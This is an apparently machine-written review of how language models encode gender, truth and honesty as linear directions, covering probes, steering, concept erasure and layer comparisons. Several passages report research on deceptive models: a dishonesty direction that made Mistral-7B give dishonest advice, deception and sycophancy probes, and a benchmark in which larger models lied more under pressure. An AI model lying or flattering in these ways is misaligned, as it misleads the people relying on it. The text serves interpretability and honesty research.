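# How Language Models Encode Gender, Truth and Honesty as Linear Directions, Layer by Layer

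## What it means for a model to encode gender, truth or honesty as a direction

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It represents each word of the text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector many times before computing a prediction. Researchers have found directions in the space of these vectors that correspond to the gender of a person in the text, the truth of a statement and the honesty of a speaker. Examples with one of these properties lie further along its direction than examples without it. How to interpret such a finding depends on which of several claims it supports and on what exactly "gender", "truth" or "honesty" means in the experiment.

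### The residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each, called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B (a small open model) and 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary small neural network). The attention block has several heads that run in parallel, and each head takes information from the vectors of other tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. The MLP block then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a multiplication called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

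Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For each token it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added:

h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector as it enters layer l, called an activation, and u(l) is what layer l adds to it. A direction v is a vector of length one. To project the activation onto v, we multiply the two vectors component by component and add up the products, which gives a single number, v·h. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so v·h(l+1) = v·h(l) + v·u(l). If layer l adds nothing along v, the projection doesn't change. A property that an early layer records along v therefore remains in later layers unless a layer in between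 cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do cancel what earlier layers added, perhaps to free up room.

A second reason to look for directions rather than single components is that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior, so nothing in this structure makes an individual component especially meaningful.

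Real models show some of this persistence. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found that one layer places a feature in a small subspace of the residual stream and a later layer picks it up from there. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, estimated a dishonesty direction separately at each of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. Directions from neighbouring layers were similar, and those from the last ten layers were very similar to one another. This similarity was local, so it does not justify assuming one fixed direction across all layers. Researchers often apply a direction from one layer at another simply because the vectors have the same number of components, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this does not make the two layers' spaces interchangeable.

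### From word vectors to the linear representation hypothesis

The idea predates today's language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a recurrent network, an earlier design that processes text word by word, on 320 million words of broadcast news. They examined the vectors it had learned for single words and found that pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen".

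They tested this with analogies. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed x(b) − x(a) + x(c) and chose the word whose vector made the smallest angle with the result. On 8,000 grammatical questions (good is to better as rough is to what?), their best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. That is striking for a network that had not been taught any grammar, but the method still failed on most questions. Results of this kind have also continued to depend on the test used. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

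Word vectors of this sort are static, so "flat" has the same vector in every sentence. They can encode gender or tense. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) observes that they cannot encode truthfulness. "The world is flat" is false, but not because of the word "flat" alone. The residual stream of a modern model differs from static word vectors because attention has mixed information from other words in the sentence into each token's vector.

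The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to these context-dependent vectors. It holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025 alone, but they are unsure whether it should be called a hypothesis. The claim that every feature is a direction is false, since models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no counterexample could refute the weaker claim that some features are directions. They propose limiting the claim to one feature in one model, at one place in the network and on one body of data, so that it can be proved wrong.

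*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines the hypothesis precisely at a model's output. The model computes a final vector λ(x) from a context x, and each word y has an unembedding vector γ(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). A concept such as male→female consists of counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in gender, such as man and woman or king and queen. The concept has a linear representation if the differences between paired vectors, such as γ(woman) − γ(man) and γ(queen) − γ(king), all point in the same direction.

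A probe follows from this in one line of algebra:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The product of the final vector λ(x) and the shared direction of the pair differences therefore predicts whether the next word will be the female or the male one. To change the prediction, one adds to λ(x) a vector that has a positive product with the male→female direction and a zero product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as English→French. This makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the relative probability of "king" and "roi".

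The vector for predicting a concept and the vector for changing it generally differ. Training constrains only the products λ·γ, so stretching the space of λ and compensating in the space of γ changes the angles within each space without changing any prediction. Park and colleagues therefore chose a rule for measuring angles that makes independent concepts perpendicular, and proved that the two vectors coincide under this rule. They tested it on Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where the pair differences lined up for 26 of 27 concepts; the exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male→female vector to the context "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", and at the highest strength "king" was no longer among the top five.

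This is the cleanest result in the field, but people often cite it for more than it covers. It concerns only the final vector, and Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the model, which the theorems do not cover, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The method also needs pairs of single words. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that truthfulness has no such pairs. A false statement can end in any word. A sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal, but again only at the last layer.

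### Reading, shifting and steering

Under Park and colleagues' assumptions three claims come as a package. Elsewhere in a model each needs its own evidence:

- A linear probe can read the property off the activation. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum w·h + b and compares it with zero (how researchers fit the weights is a separate matter).
- Changing the property in the text, and nothing else, shifts the activation by about the same vector every time.
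- Adding that vector to the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering, changes the output to match.

The weights that read a feature can point in a different direction from the shift the feature causes, as a toy example shows. Suppose activations have two components, a female referent contributes (1, 0), and a formal tone contributes (1, 1). A text with amount g of the first and f of the second has the activation (g + f, f). The weights that recover g are (1, −1), because (g + f) − f = g. This probe recovers g exactly, and a female referent always causes the same shift, but the two vectors point 45 degrees apart. Mistakenly steering with the probe's weights, by adding (1, −1), raises the gender reading by two and lowers the formality by one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the same construction with cats and happiness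 in place of gender and tone. Yao and colleagues complain that researchers routinely use one vector for the other because software stores both as plain lists of numbers.

A probe can also succeed without a constant shift, as long as every change from male to female moves the activation somewhat along w, whatever else each change does. The probe may also rely on a feature that merely correlates with gender. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in its training data are mostly about men, it can learn to treat French as evidence of maleness.

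Conversely, each feature may add a fixed vector to the activation, yet linear probes may be unable to recover all the features. Garg and colleagues consider a model that stores a great many features this way, with at most k of them present in any one text. For some decoding method to recover all the features, the number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to k. Linear probes need it to grow nearly with the square of k, because the small overlaps with other features add up. When the number of dimensions falls between these two requirements, linear probes miss some features that another method could recover.

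Neither kind of evidence shows that the model uses the property. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, since information can be present in the residual stream without any later layer acting on it. Steering tests directly for an effect, but the effects are uneven. Braun tested steering on a chat version of LLaMA-2, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He reports that steering often works on average but, on particular questions, has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. It was more reliable where the individual shifts pointed in similar directions. So the claims support one another in practice, though none entails the next.

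Successful steering also does not prove that the model ordinarily relies on the vector, because a large enough push can move activations to places where no normal text would put them. It can also be unclear how the vector changes the output. Golechha and Dao added their dishonesty direction at layer 15 of Mistral-7B and got dishonest advice on all 20 of their test requests. When they passed the same direction directly through the unembedding, the top word was "fake", with a probability under 1%, and fragments such as "ango" and "rub" were close behind. The later layers therefore did more with the vector than raise the probability of dishonest-sounding words.

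### Three different properties

All of this depends on the experimenter picking the right property. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The activations did encode the board, but by player rather than by color.

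Gender is the easiest of the three to define. In "The queen signed the letter", the word "queen" indicates the person's gender. Gender is an entity-level attribute, which means it belongs to one person, so "The queen thanked her brother" contains two people with different values. Studies of gender can still measure different things. Park and colleagues used pairs of nouns, while others have used sentences like "I asked the nurse a question, and ...", where no word states the nurse's gender and the experiment measures the gender the model associates with the nurse.

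Truth is a property of a whole statement. "The world is flat" is false even though no single word in it is, while "The pancake is flat" can be true. To tell them apart, a model needs to apply knowledge from its training to the subject and predicate together. A gender signal can appear on the token "queen", but a truth signal cannot appear on "world" because the claim is not yet complete.

Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes. In "The clerk, who thought the bank closed at six, told the customer it closed at five," the clerk is dishonest even if the bank does close at five. A clerk who sincerely says five when the bank closes at four is honest but wrong. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) formally defines an assertion as honest if its content is among the speaker's beliefs, and true if it holds in the environment. Honesty is also a context-level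 trait that can affect everything a speaker says in a passage, whereas gender applies to a single person in it.

Truth and honesty also differ when measured in language models. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that pressured them to state something false, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A test that scored only correct answers would not have shown this. Papers also define the terms differently. For Ren and colleagues, a lie must contradict the speaker's belief, whereas Golechha and Dao use "lying" for stating falsehoods and "dishonesty" for contradicting a belief.

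Researchers are interested in an internal honesty signal partly because judging honesty by behaviour has limits. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs. It proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers that human judges would rate as true.

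Honesty may require more than a match between what a speaker says and believes. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) gives the case of Orelia, who advises a king on the word of an oracle she trusts. She is honest only if she also thinks the king would accept such a source as grounds for planning a battle. Experiments on activations use the simpler standard, a match between statement and belief, but even that is hard to apply. A speaker may believe neither a claim nor its opposite. The logical definition above cannot express this case, which Ren and colleagues count separately as "no belief". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

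## How a direction is found and how layers are compared

To find a direction, researchers start with texts they can label, some with the property and some without it. They run the texts through the model, save the activation of a chosen token at every layer, and fit a separate linear probe to each layer's activations. They then test each probe on texts left out of its training. Several choices in this process affect which direction they find and which layer performs best.

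### From texts to activations

The two classes of text should differ in the property being studied and in as little else as possible. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built true and false statements from fixed templates, such as a city paired with the right or the wrong country. To study deception, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made two texts from each of 306 true facts. One text begins with an instruction that describes the assistant as honest, and the other with one that describes it as deceptive. In both, the assistant then starts to state the fact, and the text stops five words before the end of the fact. They took activations only from the words of the fact, because the instruction contains the label. Attention can still carry information from the instruction to those words, so a probe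 could detect the instruction rather than an intention to deceive.

The researcher must also choose which token's activation to use. Common choices are the last token, an average over all tokens, and the token that contains the answer. Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. At the last word, activations sometimes differed mainly by which word it was, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

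Bajwa and Poesio compared these choices on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In conversations about high-stakes situations, the evidence is spread over the whole text. Averaging a logistic probe's scores over all tokens gave 0.774 on an unfamiliar kind of conversation, against 0.687 for the best last-token probe. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, a last-token probe did best (0.879). Sycophantic and candid replies in that dataset differ mostly in the final word, so averaging weakened the signal. Which tokens work best therefore depends partly on how the dataset is worded.

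Testing on held-out texts is essential because each activation has so many components (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). With a few hundred training examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling perfectly, even a meaningless one. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes ranked the right answer among their top ten at least 95% of the time in training, but 426 of them did so less than 10% of the time on new data.

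### Three formulas and a worked example

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how widely examples of the same class spread along each axis and how the axes vary together. The three standard methods are:

- **Difference of means:** w = μ₊ − μ₋.
- **Linear discriminant analysis (LDA):** w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which gives less weight to axes along which examples of the same class vary a lot.
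- **Logistic regression:** the probe assigns an example h the probability P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). A computer searches for the w and b that minimize the sum of −log P(correct label) over the training examples, usually plus a penalty on large weights.

Suppose activations have two components, the class means are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and both classes are equally common and normally distributed. Within each class, the variance is 1 on the first axis and 9 on the second. The difference of means is (2, 2), which points along (1, 1). The class means fall at 2 and −2 when projected onto (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 1 + 9 = 10. With the threshold at zero, accuracy is Φ(2/√10) ≈ 74%, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution less than z standard deviations above its mean.

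LDA divides each component by its variance, which gives (1, 1/9). The projected means are now 10/9 and −10/9, and the variance is 1 + 9/81 = 10/9. Accuracy rises to Φ(√(10/9)) ≈ 85% because the noisy second axis has only one ninth the weight of the first.

As in the earlier example of gender and tone, the best probe's direction differs from the shift that the property causes. The average negative example must shift by (2, 2) to reach the average positive one. A shift of about (2.2, 0.24) along the discriminant changes the LDA probe's score by the same amount but barely moves the activation along the second axis. If later layers read the second axis, this shift will have little effect on them.

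Marks and Tegmark found a gap of this kind in a real model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They fitted directions on statements about cities and added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. Adding the difference-of-means direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way from its usual answers for false statements to its usual answers for true ones. Adding the logistic regression direction moved them only 13% of the way, although the two kinds of probe classified statements with similar accuracy.

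Logistic regression is closely related to LDA. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data, and the same covariance in both classes, the two give the same direction. With limited data, LDA runs into a practical problem: it has to estimate a matrix with thousands of rows from fewer examples than that, and such a matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore used

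w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to LDA, and a very large one gives the difference of means. In the two-dimensional example, setting λ to the average variance, 5, gives roughly (1, 0.43) and an accuracy of 81%.

Sadeghi and Becker varied λ for truthfulness and sentiment directions in three models from different developers. Probes worked best with λ near the average variance, where their AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the difference of means. They compared all directions at strengths that had the same side effect on unrelated text, so no direction could do better merely because it was applied more strongly.

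### Finding a direction without labels, and removing one

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart. Without labels, it cannot determine which end of the direction is "true". It can also find a direction for any other property that differs within every pair.

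Researchers also use directions to erase concepts from activations. To remove a unit direction v, they subtract each activation's component along it: h′ = h − (v·h)v. One round may not be enough. If we remove the discriminant in the worked example, the class means still differ along the perpendicular axis, and a new probe is about 62% accurate. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction until new probes do no better than guessing. In two dimensions, two rounds are enough, but only because they reduce every activation to zero.

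Removing (1, 1) instead makes the two class means equal in a single step. No linear probe can then achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses this fact and computes, in one formula, the smallest average change to the activations that makes the class means equal.

### Four meanings of "strongest layer"

A study that names the layer where a property is strongest may be using any of four measures:

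1. **Accuracy on the training task:** how well the layer's probe classifies held-out examples of the kind it trained on.
2. **Variance ratio:** the variance between classes along the direction, divided by the variance within them. In the worked example it is 4/10 = 0.4 for the difference of means and 1.11 for LDA, which is the direction that maximizes it.
3. **Transfer:** how well the probe classifies a kind of data it did not train on.
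4. **Effect on the output:** how much the model's answer changes when the researcher replaces the layer's activation with one from another run (activation patching) or adds the direction to it.

For normally distributed classes like those above, accuracy is Φ of the square root of the variance ratio, so the first two measures agree until accuracy nears 100%. A layer with a ratio of 9 has an accuracy of 99.87%, and one with a ratio of 16 has 99.997%. On 500 held-out statements we would expect less than one error from either, so measured accuracy can't reliably separate the two layers, although their ratios clearly differ. But a high ratio can also come from a narrow dataset, since statements from a single template vary little within each class.

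The layer where a probe transfers best to other datasets can be yet another one, because a probe can score perfectly on its training data by using a feature specific to that data. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, for instance, the direction from false to true statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations, and the two align only in later layers.

Patching instead measures how replacing an activation changes the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced activations one at a time with those from a run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three groups of activations shifted the answer towards "TRUE". The first, at the city's name, probably encoded which city it was. The second was at the end of the statement, and the third, at the end of the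 prompt, already encoded the model's answer. Only the second group is a good candidate for a representation of truth. The layer with the largest effect may therefore be one that encodes the city or the answer "TRUE" rather than the truth of the statement.

In practice too, the best layer can depend on the measure. Bajwa and Poesio chose the best layer for detecting each behaviour, and separately the five neighbouring layers where steering (adding the direction) most changed the model's judgment of a transcript. For deception the choices overlapped, with layer 12 chosen for detection and layers 11–15 for steering. For high-stakes situations and sycophancy, detection worked best at layers 20 and 19 respectively, but steering worked best at layers 6–10.

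Other studies find the opposite order. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on completing prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". At layer 15, a small neural network could recover the right answer for more than 70% of prompts in each of five task families, yet steering there had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where the model's unembedding could pick out some of the answers. Some of the difference may be because Billa steered towards a particular next word, while Bajwa and Poesio steered towards a judgment about a whole passage.

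Models that handle sound or images also show no general rule for how the best layer for probing relates to the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared three models by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. The best layer for probing ranged from 0.29 to 1.00, while the best layer for steering stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that, for a speaker's sex or gender in the speech model Whisper, probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. The two measures were not correlated across layers. For age in a different speech model, the two peaks were one layer apart.

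The best layer for steering can differ from the best layer for probing, partly because a probe only needs the information to be present, while steering also depends on what later layers do with the change. A change made too late leaves few layers to act on it, and one made too early may not last to the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that a change at a single layer disappeared within a few layers, whereas changes over a range of layers lasted to the output.

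### Why a "best layer" may mean little

Accuracy often rises in the early layers and then stays flat. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that probes of place and time level off around the middle of the network. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and layers 12 and 13 both reached exactly 1. They reported layer 12 because they broke ties by taking the earliest layer, and a different tie-break would have given layer 13. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer at relative depth 0.44 before running their experiments. In a later sweep over ten depths, that layer's average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

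A plateau is what the residual stream would lead us to expect, since a property persists there until a later layer cancels or drowns it. Easy test data add to the effect, since many layers can reach the maximum score. Small test sets blur what differences remain. With 200 held-out statements and a true accuracy of 95%, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. (Testing all layers on the same statements makes comparisons somewhat more precise than this.)

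When many layers are compared using noisy scores, the highest score also tends to overstate that layer's accuracy. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one part of the data and reporting its score on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) did this for probes at twelve layers per model and found that the peak score overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. This bias is small, but it can exceed the gap between the best layer and the next when neighboring layers score almost the same.

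In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) locate where a property first appears, rather than where it peaks, by finding the layer at which the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply. For truthfulness, this was layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B but layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 14 in Gemma, removing internal features that contributed to the probe score but not to the next-word prediction lowered the truth score by more than a quarter and changed the next word for 25% of prompts. The same intervention in Llama changed almost nothing, which makes it doubtful that the model computes truthfulness at layer 1.

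### Controls

A high score still needs something to compare it with. One standard comparison uses a control task, in which the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains a probe of the same kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure, called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If every example gets its own random label, a probe should score about 50% on held-out examples, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports 48.75%. Random-label controls are more informative when training and test examples share something a probe could memorize. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning to predict whether the model would succeed. Success rates differ by position, so a probe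 could score well by recognizing the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves that position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this second control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

Control scores can vary by layer too. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for a signal that a model had memorized a text. Its control score, which measures how well a probe can tell texts apart for reasons other than memorization, reached about 0.8 in the middle layers of Mistral-7B. Without this control, much of the apparent peak in those layers would have looked like memorization. A comparison of layers should therefore subtract each layer's own control score rather than a single score for the whole model.

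Training a probe on random labels cannot reveal whether the real labels are confounded, meaning correlated with another property, because shuffling breaks their link to both properties. Truth is easily confounded with how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.95 between the truth of their translation statements and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigned to them. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.89, because adding "not" makes the familiar completion false. They therefore also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These probes separated true from false translations well but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge, so probability alone cannot explain the success of the truth probes.

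A wording-only baseline tests for confounds more broadly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trains ordinary classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the same texts, without any language model. Their accuracy is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the gap between them is the headroom. A probe's normalized score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

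U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A raw score has to be compared with the floor, since a score of 0.6 is impressive if the floor is 0.1 but shows nothing if the floor is also 0.6. Garg usually cannot measure the ceiling for published probes of language models and sets it to 1.

Garg applied this to Marks and Tegmark's truth probes. Within a single dataset, wording was mostly a poor guide to truth, but on the number comparisons it reached 97–99%, because a statement that a very large number is larger than another is usually true. High accuracy there shows little about the model. Transfer is the better test, since wording cues from one dataset seldom help with another:

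| Training data → test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations → negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" → translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities → negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the wording classifier performs at chance and the probes are nearly perfect, which is strong evidence that the probes use something the model adds to the text. In the last two rows, the wording cues reverse between training and test, so the wording classifier falls below chance, and some of the probes also go wrong. The probes that succeeded were trained on statements together with their opposites.

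Probes for a chatbot user's gender do much worse on the same check. On conversations in which language models played users of a given gender, the published probe reached 94% and the wording classifier 92%, a difference within the margin of error. Garg notes that this doesn't show the model lacks a representation of gender. The conversations were written to make the user's gender apparent, so the wording classifier scores too high for a probe to do clearly better. The wording classifier fell to 76% when it was trained on conversations from one model and tested on those from another, so some of its cues came from the style of the model that wrote the text.

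A better text classifier could raise the floor. The classifier also doesn't draw on facts about the world, so a probe could score above the floor without detecting truth, by detecting how strongly "Paris" and "France" are associated or whether people commonly believe a claim. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate truth from common belief.

### Combining layers

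If many layers carry a property about equally well, a detector can combine them instead of relying on one. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a separate predictor at each layer and extract one or more directions from it. They project the layer's activation onto these directions, combine the resulting numbers from all layers into one list, and train a final predictor on that list. The predictors can be linear or logistic regressions, or a nonlinear method, in which case they extract the directions that most affect its output.

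They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with four tasks related to hallucination, the generation of false or unsupported content. The best combination of layers beat the best single layer on three tasks: 93.8% against 92.8%, 84.6% against 82.0%, and 68.4% against 63.9%. On the fourth, the best single layer scored higher, 70.2% against 66.7%, but that test had only 50 examples and the margins of error overlap. Plain logistic regression improved most, from 71.0% to 81.8%, on the task that reused directions learned from a different kind of hallucination data. This fits the argument for combining layers, because the best layer for one kind of data may not be the best for another.

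Averaging across layers is a simpler alternative. *Telling FIBS* (2026) averages the outputs of deception probes over all layers where the probe's training loss is below 0.6, compared with about 0.69 for guessing. This cutoff excludes only layers whose probes learned almost nothing, and it doesn't use the test data. In the final probes, all six layers met the cutoff.

Combining layers improves detection but makes it harder to tell where the property is represented. Neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so the final predictor can divide its weight among them in many ways with nearly the same result. A large weight on one layer is therefore weak evidence that the property is strongest there.

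## The gender of people mentioned in a text

Of the three properties, gender is the easiest to follow through a model. One word can determine it, and it affects which pronoun the model predicts next. Suppose a model reads "Anna said that she had lost" and predicts the next word. The token "she" has its own embedding, so gender can be read from it before the first layer runs. In some later layer, attention copies information from "she" to "lost", the token from which the model makes its prediction. Further layers then use that information to score "her" higher than "his".

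No word in "The nurse was fired because" states the nurse's gender, so the model first has to add its association between nurses and women to the vector for "nurse". Attention can then carry that information to later words. The model has to do the same with a diagnosis such as prostate cancer. Researchers have found gender at each of these stages, which is partly why the layers they name range from the first to nearly the last.

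*Beyond Components* (2025) tests the copying step. Each attention head has a matrix that determines what it adds to the current token when it attends to another one. The study splits these matrices into separate directions and picks out those associated with gender. It then replaces the values along these directions with their averages for the opposite gender and amplifies the result. The model then mostly produced "she" after masculine cues and "he" after feminine ones.

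In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found two pathways by which "princess" leads to "her", even in a tiny model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and looks for the pieces that a given prediction needs. In the attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads, so there may be no single "gender head" to find. They also warn about short explanations, based on a different task. Fourteen pieces seemed to be enough to predict a closing bracket, but the prediction failed completely when the researchers removed the other pieces in the most damaging combination.

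### A gender direction in the middle of GPT-J

Some early causal experiments used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. *Gender Vectors in ROME's Latent Space* builds on ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The author made 1,000 edits, each meant to flip the gender the model assigned to one first name, so that "Name: Ben. Gender:" would continue with "Female". A linear classifier trained on 70% of the edits distinguished male-to-female from female-to-male edits in the remaining 30% without error. The author then used the classifier to construct one vector. Adding it made the model label new female names as male, and subtracting it made the model label male names as female, though the method failed for "Sabrina". Every edit was at the same layer, so the experiment does not compare layers.

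Fabien Roger, at the auditing organisation SaferAI, compared five layers of GPT-J in a post on the Alignment Forum. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, such as A, "but her favorite color is", and B, "but his favorite color is". Let h_A and h_B be their activations after some layer. Roger patches only the part that lies along a unit direction d:

h′ = h_B + ((h_A − h_B)·d) d

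If d captures everything about gender that the later layers use, the model should now continue sentence B as it would have continued A. Roger's method, Causal Direction Extraction (CDE), searches for the direction that comes closest to this. Let P_A be the model's next-word probabilities for sentence A, and P′ its probabilities for B after the patch. CDE chooses d to minimize the sum, over all training pairs, of

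KL(P_A ‖ P′) + KL(P′ ‖ P_A)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and its value depends on their order. Using both orders penalizes the patched model for giving likely words too little probability or unlikely words too much. Difference of means and logistic regression depend on how the two classes lie in activation space, whereas CDE depends only on the output, so it does not capture gender information that the later layers never use.

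Roger fitted directions on simple sentences, such as "She took", which should be followed by "her". The harder tests included "Her favorite color is", completed with "pink" or "blue", and "Arden loves to dance, but", completed with "she" or "he". In these tests, the cue or the answer is a stereotype. Directions from the middle layers transferred fairly well to these sentences and to French, although all the training sentences were in English. Directions from early and late layers did not transfer as well. Roger had expected this because patching near the input or output may only swap one word for another.

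Directions from ordinary classifiers did badly in the middle layers. Patching along the plain "she minus he" direction, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors, also failed there, though it worked on simple sentences at the last layer. That fits the theory of Park and colleagues, which guarantees such a direction's usefulness only for the final vector. RLACE, which looks for the direction whose removal leaves linear classifiers unable to separate the classes, did nearly as well as CDE. Roger later played down the small gap between the two methods because RLACE's results vary from run to run.

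The best direction also rotated gradually from layer to layer, so directions from distant layers had little in common. The later layers may have come to rely on a new direction without the model erasing the earlier signal.

Roger has since become less enthusiastic about CDE, for two reasons. It worked much less well on ordinary web text in which a program had swapped the pronouns and names, while removing the difference-of-means direction still worked reasonably well there. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. The original experiments used only five training templates and eleven test templates, so CDE may have found a direction that suits short, tidy sentences. The patching score also does not penalize a direction for carrying other information along with gender. The transfer to French remains good evidence that something more general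 than word-swapping happens in the middle layers, but the claim that one direction captures gender in GPT-J is weaker than it first looked.

### From a diagnosis to a patient's gender

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied which gender a model gives a patient when it is told the patient's disease but not their gender. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open 32-layer model, to write short descriptions of invented patients with a given disease. The patient was a woman in 98% of the descriptions for sarcoidosis and 94% of those for multiple sclerosis, compared with about 64% and 76% of real patients in the United States.

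To locate the source of this preference, they ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the output of the MLP block at the token "Male" in every layer. They then put this output in place of the MLP output at one token of the disease prompt, in the same layer, and measured

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

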